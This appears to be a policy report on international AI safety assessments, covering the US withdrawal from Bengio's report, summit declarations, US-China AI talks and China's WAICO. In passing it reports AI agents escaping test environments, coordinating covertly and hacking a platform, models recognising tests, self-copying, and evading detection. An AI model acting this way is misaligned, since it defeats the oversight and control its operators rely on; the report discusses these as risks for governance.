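The 2026 edition is slightly more cautious than its predecessor about how likely loss of control is. The 2025 edition reported that some experts consider it likely, and the 2026 edition omits this. But the 2026 edition still lists human extinction among the outcomes that some experts find credible, and it gives much more specific evidence. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

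### What Bengio confirmed about the US decision

On the day of publication, Bengio confirmed in an interview that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition. He said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The published rules do not call for signatures, so he presumably meant that the US government did not want its name on the list. The government has given no official reason, and the Commerce Department, which had supplied both American nominees, did not respond to questions.

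American officials may have objected to something in the text, or they may have been pulling out of international projects in general. The timing suggests a general withdrawal, because Trump had ordered the US out of 66 international bodies less than four weeks earlier. But the officials had read drafts and could have objected to much of the content. Michael Kratsios of the White House had already dismissed existential risk, which the International AI Safety Report treats as a subject of serious disagreement among experts. The American comments on the drafts might settle the question, but they are not public.

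### What changed without the United States

The biggest change in content between the two editions is the narrower scope. Bengio dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. He explained that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN panel he was soon to co-chair. There is no evidence that he was also trying to keep American support by dropping bias and the environment, two subjects the Trump administration dislikes, and the report lost that support anyway.

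The American withdrawal had little visible effect on who wrote the text. Twelve of the 30 writers of the 2025 edition worked at American universities, compared with nine of the 33 in 2026. This small fall may simply be because Bengio, the chair, needed fewer specialists in the dropped subjects. The US government had no say, because Bengio picks the writers and none of those in either edition worked for an American federal agency. The IPCC was more exposed because many of its American authors were federal scientists.

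American companies did not withdraw either. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second. Their participation is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that American developers would refuse to help an assessment their government had rejected, though they reviewed a draft of the 2026 edition before the American decision became public and so have not yet faced that choice. Reviewing a draft is also a much smaller commitment than opening internal safety records. Zhipu, the only Chinese company to review the 2025 edition, is not on the 2026 list of reviewers.

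The International AI Safety Report still relies heavily on American evidence. Its examples of models recognising tests come from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Its evidence on how well models can copy themselves to other machines comes from British government tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. It even cites evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. An American nominee might have suggested better evidence or helped to get information that companies had not published, but this is conjecture.

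Outside the US government, the 2026 edition had a normal reception. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords. CSIS held a seminar on the report in Washington a week after publication. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in China Daily, described the seminar as one of the first in-depth public examinations of the report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also drew on the report, but Bengio sat on its steering committee, so it is not independent evidence of the report's influence.

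The clearest loss is that no one in the US government now has the job of commenting on drafts and promoting the findings at home. The effect on other governments is unknown. Officials who dislike the report could use the American absence as an excuse to ignore it, but there is no record of any doing so. Bengio thinks broader international agreement on the science is better, even though the report does not depend on American support.

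### Four political texts and who signed them

Governments have also signed joint statements about AI that are separate from both scientific assessments. These statements are easier to mistake for agreement on the science than the report is, because governments did not sign the report.

At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, governments signed a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They pledged to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The technology news site eWeek reported that 60 countries signed, including China, while the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation in his speech at the summit and warned against working with authoritarian governments. A British spokesperson said only that Britain signs initiatives that are in its national interest.

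A year later governments prepared another declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The day before its release, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said he hoped more than 80 countries would endorse it. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site, wrote that same day that the United States would apparently not be one of them, and quoted Kratsios again rejecting global governance of AI. That forecast may have been wrong, since a government can reject global governance and still sign a nonbinding declaration.

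Norway and Finland wrote the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In remarks published by Global Issues, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said that 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by 20 November 2026. He did not list the states, so his remarks do not show whether the United States or China signed.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which came out of a summit hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, is the text that deals most directly with loss of control. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the official list of that day's signatories. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

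| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed | Press report by eWeek |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India hoped for more than 80 countries | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Common Dreams, the day before |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Gill's count, without names |
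| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies on the day; 17 states and 10 developers by 20 November | Did not sign on the day | Did not sign on the day | Official list; Gill's later count |

The two counts for the Paris Declaration are probably both right. The Dutch list covers the leaders and chief executives who signed on 9 November, and Gill spoke eleven days later. Another eight states and one developer had presumably joined by then, although he may also have counted governments that expressed support without signing. He did not name the additional states or the developer, so the official list shows only that neither the United States nor China signed on 9 November.

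The companies' signatures may matter more than those of several governments. Developers who signed the declaration promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore made public promises about control that the US government had not made when they signed. But the developers promised to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves them a great deal of discretion.

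### Why a signature is not a finding

In the Paris Declaration, governments and companies commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, including "loss of control". The signatories therefore accept that loss of control is a risk worth preparing for, but they do not state how likely it is, whether current models could cause it or whether existing methods would prevent it. A government that thinks the risk is tiny could still sign in good faith.

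A scientific finding has to answer those questions. If a government has endorsed a finding, critics can quote it against any minister who later calls the technology safe. They can use the Paris Declaration only to complain that a signatory has broken a promise. The signatories did agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which could make it easier for them to agree on findings later.

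A government can also accept the science but refuse to sign a political statement. Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, less than two weeks after it published the first edition of Bengio's report, for which it had also provided the secretariat. Its refusal doesn't show what it thought of the evidence, and the US refusal at the same summit is just as poor a guide to what American officials believe about loss of control. China signed the statement and has nominated an expert for both editions of the report, but it has not endorsed anything either edition says about loss of control.

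The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States and China both signed, comes closer to a jointly endorsed finding than most political texts. In it, governments stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", including, in Bengio and colleagues' summary, issues of control. But they signed it before Bengio's team had assessed any evidence, and it does not address whether current methods of control work. Either government could therefore stand by the declaration and still reject everything the team has since written about loss of control.

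## Whether the United States would join a government-approved AI assessment

No international body yet asks governments to approve an AI assessment line by line, so the United States has never had to accept or refuse one. Since 2025, American officials have spoken often about international work on AI, nearly always with hostility. But they have also made agreements with China and with allies that are not very consistent with those statements.

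### What American officials have rejected

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set out the US position most fully at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. He rejected "all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He argued that overregulation stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He said progress would come from free citizens, prudent statesmen and sovereign nations, not from "bureaucratic management".

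None of that rules out a scientific assessment, but Kratsios also listed "so-called existential risk" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endanger progress. An official who believes this has already decided what an assessment should find, though he could still send a delegate to one.

Kratsios did tell the Council that improper use of AI can erode deterrence, destabilise relations between states and reinforce systems of political control. The US government acknowledged these risks in a formal UN meeting, although all of them concern people misusing AI, not AI that people cannot stop. At the same meeting, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said it was essential that AI remain under human control. He also wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI, which Kratsios rejected.

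In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said again that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, made a similar argument in June at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. He presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and argued that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He offered partner countries "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs rather than control over every layer of the technology.

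IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) conflates Helberg's speech with a harsher one by Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state. Landau wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN or in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led body whose founding agreement 29 countries signed the following month. Helberg objected to regulation. Two weeks later, Katie Strickland of the White House science office spoke about growth and adoption at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva.

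Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds that he refused to treat rapid progress as a reason to pause. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that "there is no global government", according to IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026).

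| Speaker and occasion | Shared science | UN authority | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios, Security Council, September 2025 | Dismisses existential risk as ideology | Rejects | Rejects |
| Helberg, Washington, June 2026 | No objection reported | No objection reported | Opposes a restrictive approach |
| Landau, Washington, June 2026 | No objection reported | Rejects | Rejects global governance in general |
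| Strickland, Geneva, July 2026 | No objection reported | Took part in a UN meeting | No objection reported |
| Kratsios, Security Council, September 2026 | No objection reported | Rejects | Rejects, and opposes a pause |

The word "drift" in the latest statement is important because American officials expect a shared description of AI's risks to turn into rules. The UN's leadership has given them some reason to expect this. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the UN's scientific panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from". In the same speech, he asked governments to use the panel in building the risk framework that he also promoted in Bridgetown.

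The American complaint is accurate about what Guterres wants, but it is weaker as a prediction about scientific assessments. Governments approved IPCC summaries for more than three decades, and the United States took part while rejecting the Kyoto Protocol and leaving the Paris Agreement. But that record will not persuade an administration that voted against a UN panel with no power to make rules.

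### What the United States has joined

Two days after Kratsios's second appearance at the Council, the White House published a fact sheet on the results of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. According to the fact sheet, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries set up a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. The two countries also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

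Kratsios defended the deal on X in terms close to those he had used in New York. He wrote that the United States was "committed to diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence" but rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The commitment to dialogue is a noticeable change from his September 2025 speech, in which he offered partners American exports and dealmaking and called concern about existential risk a fixation. The doctrine evidently allows officials to discuss AI's risks with the government they most distrust, but only in bilateral talks.

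China's account partly matches the American one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel, but it cites only the White House for the claim that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence". In the English version of his opening remarks, Xi spoke of keeping "the development of AI" always under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" two months later, though in a story about the UN. If the two governments ever draft a joint finding, they may first have to agree on a term for its subject.

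The United States and China also disagree about why they are talking. Asia Times (2026) reported before the summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for talks on AI because it feared losing the race. American officials spoke of incidents, and proposed an alert system for those serious enough to threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

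Neither the US nor the Chinese government has said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. In the year's best-known case, a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN panel described the episode in a brief that September. Someone could argue that this was a domestic matter between two companies, which Washington would not have had to tell Beijing about, or that it was the kind of event the channel exists for.

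This gap is the most promising place for a first joint finding. To use the channel, officials need a list of events that trigger it, and agreeing on that list means agreeing on some facts. If the two governments agreed to report any case in which an AI system copied itself to outside servers against instructions, they would also be accepting that such a case is possible. That finding would be much weaker than "current methods cannot guarantee control", but both governments would have approved it.

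The White House said the next exchange would take place by November 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether it did. The fact sheet provided for an exchange of views but not a publication, so officials could meet several times without publishing anything that others could quote.

In November the United States and China also reached an understanding in Shenzhen on human control of military AI. That subject is outside the UN panel's mandate. The exact wording is unconfirmed, as is whether the two governments describe it the same way. Even a clear text would be a promise about how commanders should act rather than a finding about risk. A government can promise to keep people in charge of weapons while believing that nobody is in danger of losing control.

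The United States has cooperated more with its allies, at least on methods. In November 2024, under President Biden, it hosted the first meeting of an international network of government bodies that test AI models. The nine other members include Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. The Trump administration kept the American body, which is part of the Commerce Department, in the network and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its own name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

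The change of name is informative because American officials have continued work on largely the same subject under a label about measurement. Members test models jointly and compare their methods, which is closer to shared science than anything else the administration takes part in. However, the results come from technical agencies, and no government has to endorse them.

### Whether a veto would attract Washington

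An old argument is that governments protective of their sovereignty should prefer an assessment they can approve. American delegates could contest any sentence they disliked in a government-approved text, but they have no such power over what an independent panel writes about American companies. On this view, the administration would do better to ask for an AI equivalent of the IPCC than to complain about 40 experts whose text it cannot edit.

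The founding of the IPCC supports the argument. In 1985 scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, warned of serious warming, and a small independent advisory group took up the subject. Agencies in the Reagan administration disagreed about how seriously to take scientists who answered to no government. In response, the United States pressed for an intergovernmental panel, in which governments would nominate the experts and review the conclusions. Officials who wanted a climate treaty could accept the panel as a step toward one, while those who did not could accept it because it would take time and keep governments in charge. The IPCC followed in 1988.

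Other governments still reason this way. According to 尚 and 谭, Russia's deputy ambassador argued at the Security Council in September 2026 that each state should set its own controls on AI, and that any international dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Russia wants a process in which it can block strong findings on loss of control.

The United States has withdrawn from the IPCC, a body it designed, giving up its right to contest every line of the panel's summaries. This is a reason to doubt that it would join a government-approved AI assessment. The administration's hostility does not seem limited to climate, since Kratsios dismissed "climate catastrophism" and existential risk in the same sentence and for the same reason.

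The argument is also weak because a government needs a veto only if a text adopted without one would do it some harm. American officials in the late 1980s expected negotiations over emissions to follow whether or not they attended, so they had a reason to take part. The Trump administration can get nearly everything a veto would give it by staying away, since nobody can yet use a UN report on AI to restrict an American company, and ignoring the report has almost no consequences. If the administration attends, it has to spend effort on the wording and may still lose, and by Secretary of State Marco Rubio's reasoning, American participation also lends weight to the result.

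This could change if the European Union or a group of large developing countries began to cite an approved finding on loss of control when deciding which foreign models to allow. American companies would then ask Washington why it had no say over the finding's wording. The veto argument seems wrong about 2026 because its premise has not come true yet.

The strength of the veto also depends on the assessment's rules. If those rules gave governments the kind of veto that blocked the Global Environment Outlook's summary, rather than the IPCC's weaker one, a US administration might join an AI assessment in order to use it. American membership on those terms would do little to produce findings that both the United States and China accept.

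When two governments negotiate a text, either can block it. The United States could also veto any Security Council decision to commission an assessment of AI. The Council deals with peace and security, which an American diplomat listed among the UN's proper missions in the speech against the AI panel. But other permanent members would be an obstacle. Russia, which also has a veto, doubted in the 2025 debate that AI as a general topic falls within the Council's mandate, according to the UN transcript.

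### Features that would raise or lower the odds

A UN host would lower the chance of American participation more than any other feature, though the administration's hostility to the UN is not quite uniform. *The UN Isn’t Declining. It’s Decomposing* (Patrick and Zaritsky, 2026) describes an administration that supports some UN functions and lets others wither. Esther Brimmer, a former assistant secretary of state, judges in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026) that the United States does not seem ready to leave the UN entirely. American diplomats still raise AI in the UN's disarmament committee, where the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements. The administration might therefore listen to a UN security body when it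 would not listen to a UN scientific panel. A host outside the UN, such as the testing network or the G20 group of large economies, would be more likely than either to secure American participation.

The administration prefers small groups, and it seems to dislike being outnumbered. Its diplomats object that authoritarian regimes might influence UN bodies, but this explanation is weak because the administration set up the SI Dialogue with China, the most powerful authoritarian government. In a body of 193 states, many governments would also want the assessment to cover capacity-building and access to technology, and each added subject would give American officials another reason to leave.

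A narrow scope would help for that reason too, and the safest scope is security. The incident proposal that Bessent's side took to the Chinese covered only threats to national security. An assessment that covered bias and the energy use of data centres would include two of the three subjects that Kratsios called fixations, and one entitled "The existential risk of AI" would be about the third. The same scientists could instead ask "In what circumstances have AI agents acted against their operators' instructions, and how did the operators stop them?" Most of the evidence would be the same, but this question is about events that have already happened, including at American companies.

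A purely descriptive text is necessary for the United States to join, but not sufficient. The General Assembly told the UN panel to be "non-prescriptive", and the United States still opposed it. To address the worry that findings will lead to negotiations, governments could state in the founding document that no finding starts a negotiation, or can serve as the basis for one, unless every member separately agrees. Supporters of strong AI rules would strongly object to this clause because it would limit some future uses of the findings, but that seems a reasonable trade while the alternative is no findings.

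The last feature is which American agency is in charge, which outsiders tend to overlook. The hostile speeches come from the White House science office and the State Department, whereas Treasury led the incident channel and Commerce runs the testing body that works with allies. An invitation has a better chance if it goes to the officials who measure models rather than those who denounce global governance. Going through Commerce would not guarantee participation, since it also supplied the US nominees to Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report before the United States withdrew its backing.

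An assessment with these features would be a short, factual text on security incidents, written outside the UN by technical agencies from a few countries. It would barely resemble an IPCC assessment. Most of the world would have no part in it, and many governments would not think it legitimate. For now, no design that Washington could accept would also be trusted by 190 other governments.

### Pressure at home and from London

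The White House signed an accord of voluntary commitments with AI companies on 29 September 2026, the week after the summit with Xi Jinping. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

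The accord could make the United States more or less willing to join an international assessment. Auditors may produce the kind of evidence about control of AI systems that companies now keep private, and a government that has asked for audits will find it harder to call the risk imaginary. But officials can now answer any foreign proposal by pointing to a national scheme. On balance, the accord will probably make the United States less willing to join a large international body. It could make a narrow exchange of test results more likely, because American officials would have results to share.

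OpenAI and Anthropic want more international cooperation on AI than the administration has offered. At the Security Council in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common international standards for measuring advanced models' capabilities and assessing their risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states evaluate the most capable models (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Both men had slowed development at their companies that month. Amodei had also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead as a result, so he has both a commercial and a public reason to want measurements that cover China.

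This is probably the strongest domestic pressure for shared science, because it comes from firms the administration wants to see win, but it has limits. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as still divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have declared AI vital to their competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

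Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees could publish company records about loss of control, which would help any assessment. Congress could also fund international testing or tell the Commerce Department to nominate an adviser to Bengio's next report. But Trump would have to sign such a law or Congress would have to override his veto, and presidents of both parties have resisted instructions about whom to send to international meetings. The new Congress will do more to prepare for a return under a later president than to bring one about under Trump.

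The British government will raise this question with the United States most directly. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

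The G20 has several of the features that suit Washington. It is small, sits outside the UN, and includes China. It works by consensus, so the United States could not be outvoted. But the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan notes, and "independent checks" will sound to Kratsios like the control scheme he condemned.

Burnham is also asking for a commitment rather than a finding. Xi has already said in Washington that AI should always stay under human control, and American officials could probably accept some version of that principle. Britain would come closer to a joint finding if it added a factual sentence to the preamble, such as one stating that developers have seen AI agents act against instructions and that existing tests do not reliably predict when they will. The Americans would probably accept the first claim more readily than the second, because an American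 company has already had to explain such behavior, which makes it hard to deny.

### The likely answer for each type of assessment

The odds below are rough judgements for the period up to January 2029, when Trump's term ends. How the outcomes rank in likelihood is more reliable than the exact numbers.

| Type of assessment | Chance that the United States takes part | Why | What would change it |
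|---|---|---|---|
| UN assessment that governments approve line by line | Below 5% | Combines the rejected host with a large membership | Other governments use approved findings against American companies; a new president |
| General Assembly resolution endorsing a finding of the UN panel | About 5% | The United States would be accepting the panel's standing as well as the sentence | A resolution that quotes a fact about incidents and does not praise the panel |
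| International AI Safety Report, with an American nominee | About 20% | Costs little and commits the government to nothing; Commerce had a nominee until 2025 | Pressure from Congress or companies; a narrower report |
| G20 text with a factual sentence on loss of control | About 15% | Small group and consensus rule, but officials fear drift toward oversight | Britain drops "independent checks", or moves them to a separate text |
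| Findings approved by governments in the testing network | About 30% | Technical, outside the UN, and the United States already belongs | American withdrawal from the network; a first joint result that embarrasses an American company |
| US–China list of reportable AI incidents | About 35% | The channel hardly works without one | A crisis over Taiwan or trade; a false alarm |
| US–China finding that control methods are inadequate | About 10% | Neither government wants to hand the other an argument for slowing down | An incident that harms both countries |

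The last two rows differ so much because a list of incidents is useful to both governments even if they think loss of control is unlikely. The broader finding would have consequences for their own programmes, because an official in either country who accepted it would soon be asked why that country's companies are still building such systems.

Only the last three rows offer a text that the current administration might approve for its own reasons, and the allied network would leave China out. A serious incident is the event most likely to raise the odds in every row, but it would have to be worse than the one in July 2026. After that incident, in which AI agents escaped from their tests and attacked another company, the United States agreed to a telephone line and a conversation but not to a shared account of what had happened.

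## What China could do with an assessment the United States does not join

China, like the United States, has never formally accepted a finding that current methods of controlling AI are inadequate. If governments negotiated such a finding without the Americans, China would be by far the largest AI power involved, with more known computing power than all the other remaining countries combined. Nobody has set up such an assessment, so its likely use to Beijing has to be inferred from what Chinese officials say on related subjects. They say a great deal about the UN and the needs of developing countries, much less about loss of control, and almost nothing about governments approving AI science line by line.

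### What Beijing has written about control

President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and one of its principles is that AI should always remain under human control. Chinese officials have repeated the phrase since. Xi used it again in Washington on 24 September 2026, where, according to ABC News, he said that "we", presumably China and the United States, have "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good.

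| Text | What it contains on control | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI should always remain under human control | Principle |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The most advanced AI poses particular safety risks, including problems of control | General finding, shared with the United States and others |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | Future systems might gather resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people | Description of a risk |
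| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Governments should assess risks promptly and build systems for testing AI | Programme of work |
| Second version of the Framework, September 2025 | Preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle | Principle |
| Xi's remarks in Washington, September 2026 | The development of AI should always be under human control | Principle |

The 2024 framework is the most explicit of these. Its publisher, National Technical Committee 260, drafts China's cybersecurity standards under official supervision. The framework is guidance rather than law, and the committee cannot commit the state to a position in negotiations. But a Chinese delegate who wanted to approve a sentence about AI escaping human control could cite the framework as evidence that the idea was already taken seriously in China.

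None of this amounts to accepting that existing methods cannot guarantee control. The principle that AI should always stay under human control may even make that harder to accept, because a leader who has promised such control may not want to sign a statement that nobody knows how to keep the promise.

Chinese officials also adjust their emphasis to the audience. In July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which drew officials and researchers from more than 100 countries and international organisations. The introduction to Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) sums up AI's challenges as "questions about technology ethics, data security and regulatory frameworks". It gives the uneven distribution of resources and the unfair distribution of power as examples of problems needing urgent action.

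### China at the UN

The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) came out of the same conference a year earlier, one month before the General Assembly created the UN AI panel. It describes AI as a potential "international public good" that also brings unprecedented risks. The plan treats the UN as the main channel for governing AI and supports both the panel and the Global Dialogue. China voted for the panel's members in February 2026.

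The Chinese representative also asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue and to have its working methods and reports reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development, according to the United Nations. The request is reasonable for a global panel, but meeting it would leave less room in the reports for the most advanced models, which only a few countries build.

The public record does not show what the panel's two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, argued for while the July report was being drafted. They had two of the 40 votes, so they could not have imposed much.

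China has more influence through the G77, the bloc of developing countries, which negotiates at the UN as "the Group of 77 and China", although China doesn't regard itself as a member. Xinhua reported that when the Assembly created the panel in August 2025, Iraq spoke for the group and asked that developing countries take a full part in shaping AI governance, on the principles of sovereignty, fairness and transparency.

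If China proposed an AI assessment that governments approve, it would seek votes from this bloc. But the bloc has not asked for such an assessment, and according to Tony Oweke, the influence it sought over the UN panel was far less than the power to edit the findings. There is also no record of China proposing line-by-line approval.

### What WAICO is for

China could also turn to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it founded and will host in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). South Africa, Indonesia and Algeria also signed (Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on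 Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*). *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Central European think tank CEIAS, places all 29 in the Global South, though that label fits Belarus and Serbia poorly.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries followed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily praised the speed of the ratification, which came less than four months after signature, and complained that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance.

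The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Three days after the signing, Xinhua reported WAICO's priorities in more detail. The first is capacity-building through training, technical cooperation, policy exchanges and joint research. The second is matching countries that have AI resources with countries that need them, and encouraging open-source development. The third is supporting the UN, including the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the UN panel.

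None of these official accounts mentions a scientific assessment, a panel of experts or a way for members to approve findings. The closest they come is joint research, a term that could cover many kinds of work. The agreement sets out a decision-making procedure, so members could presumably commission an assessment later. But the body's founders advertise that membership puts no unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development, which makes it an unpromising place to agree that AI may be slipping out of human control.

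Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, see WAICO as a sign of China's ambition to build an alternative institutional structure. Chinese officials say it supports the UN, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. These views may both be right, since a government can use the UN for legitimacy and its own organisation for projects. Not all members have chosen between China and the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American technology supply-chain initiative, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

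### Putting a risk on record

Most simply, China could use an assessment to put on record that it recognizes loss of control as a risk of AI. Foreign officials who suspect that Beijing talks about safety only for show could then hold it to that statement. Chinese regulators already make companies register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and an internationally approved finding would help them justify asking for tests of whether those services can be controlled.

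In return, China would face critics quoting the sentence whenever a Chinese company released a more capable model. Critics could not use it against the United States in the same way, because the United States would not have joined the assessment.

The evidence that China wants this is mixed. Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the Security Council meeting of September 2026 and relayed Yoshua Bengio's warning that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He named loss of control as one of three major threats, along with catastrophic misuse and concentration of power. Xinhua is unlikely to give space to a view that the leadership wants to suppress, but reporting a Canadian scientist's opinion does not commit the Chinese government to it. China was also not among the governments that signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, although the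 declaration called for much less than a finding.

China is comfortable with the principle of human control and allows its experts and newspapers to discuss the danger, but this does not show that it wants a formal record.

### Deciding what gets studied

There is much better evidence that China cares which subjects an assessment covers. At the IPCC, its delegates fought to keep judgements of national policy out of the outlines, and won several changes. An AI assessment on the same model would give China the same chance to prevent findings on a subject by keeping it out of the outline.

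China would probably ask for chapters on access to computing power, training and open-source models, and might also want one on export controls. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* notes that Beijing calls American limits on selling advanced chips an attempt to preserve technological hegemony. Without an American delegate present, a chapter on the "unfair distribution of power" could become one about American chip policy. China would welcome that, and the United States would see it as proof that it was right to stay away.

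The UN panel's brief of 22 November 2026 shows that an ordinary scientific text can suit Chinese interests well without anyone having distorted it. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel advised that countries can build expertise by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The panel thought this could enable "sovereign AI" and let countries avoid many of AI's risks. Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models. But the advice is also sensible for a country that cannot afford a supercomputer, and China's two panel members could hardly have forced it on the other 38.

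China would have to accept that other governments could also push for chapters that suit them. European delegates might ask for one on surveillance, a subject on which the UN panel has already written sharply. The likely bargain is a broad assessment in which each camp keeps the chapters it wants. Loss of control would probably stay in, because Britain, Canada and the European Union would insist on it, but it would share a short summary with many other topics. Delegates have only a week, so time spent on chips or surveillance would leave less for discussing whether anyone can stop an AI system.

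### Standing with developing countries

Chinese officials say openly that they want to lead on AI for poorer countries. Their June 2026 white paper on global governance and the press conference that launched it promoted WAICO to any interested country (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026)). In November, the foreign ministry told Xinhua that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation with the Global South. Success would bring China votes at the UN and customers for its technology.

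An assessment would not help much with this. Most of these governments want training, data and computing power, and China can supply all three through WAICO without negotiating any text about risk.

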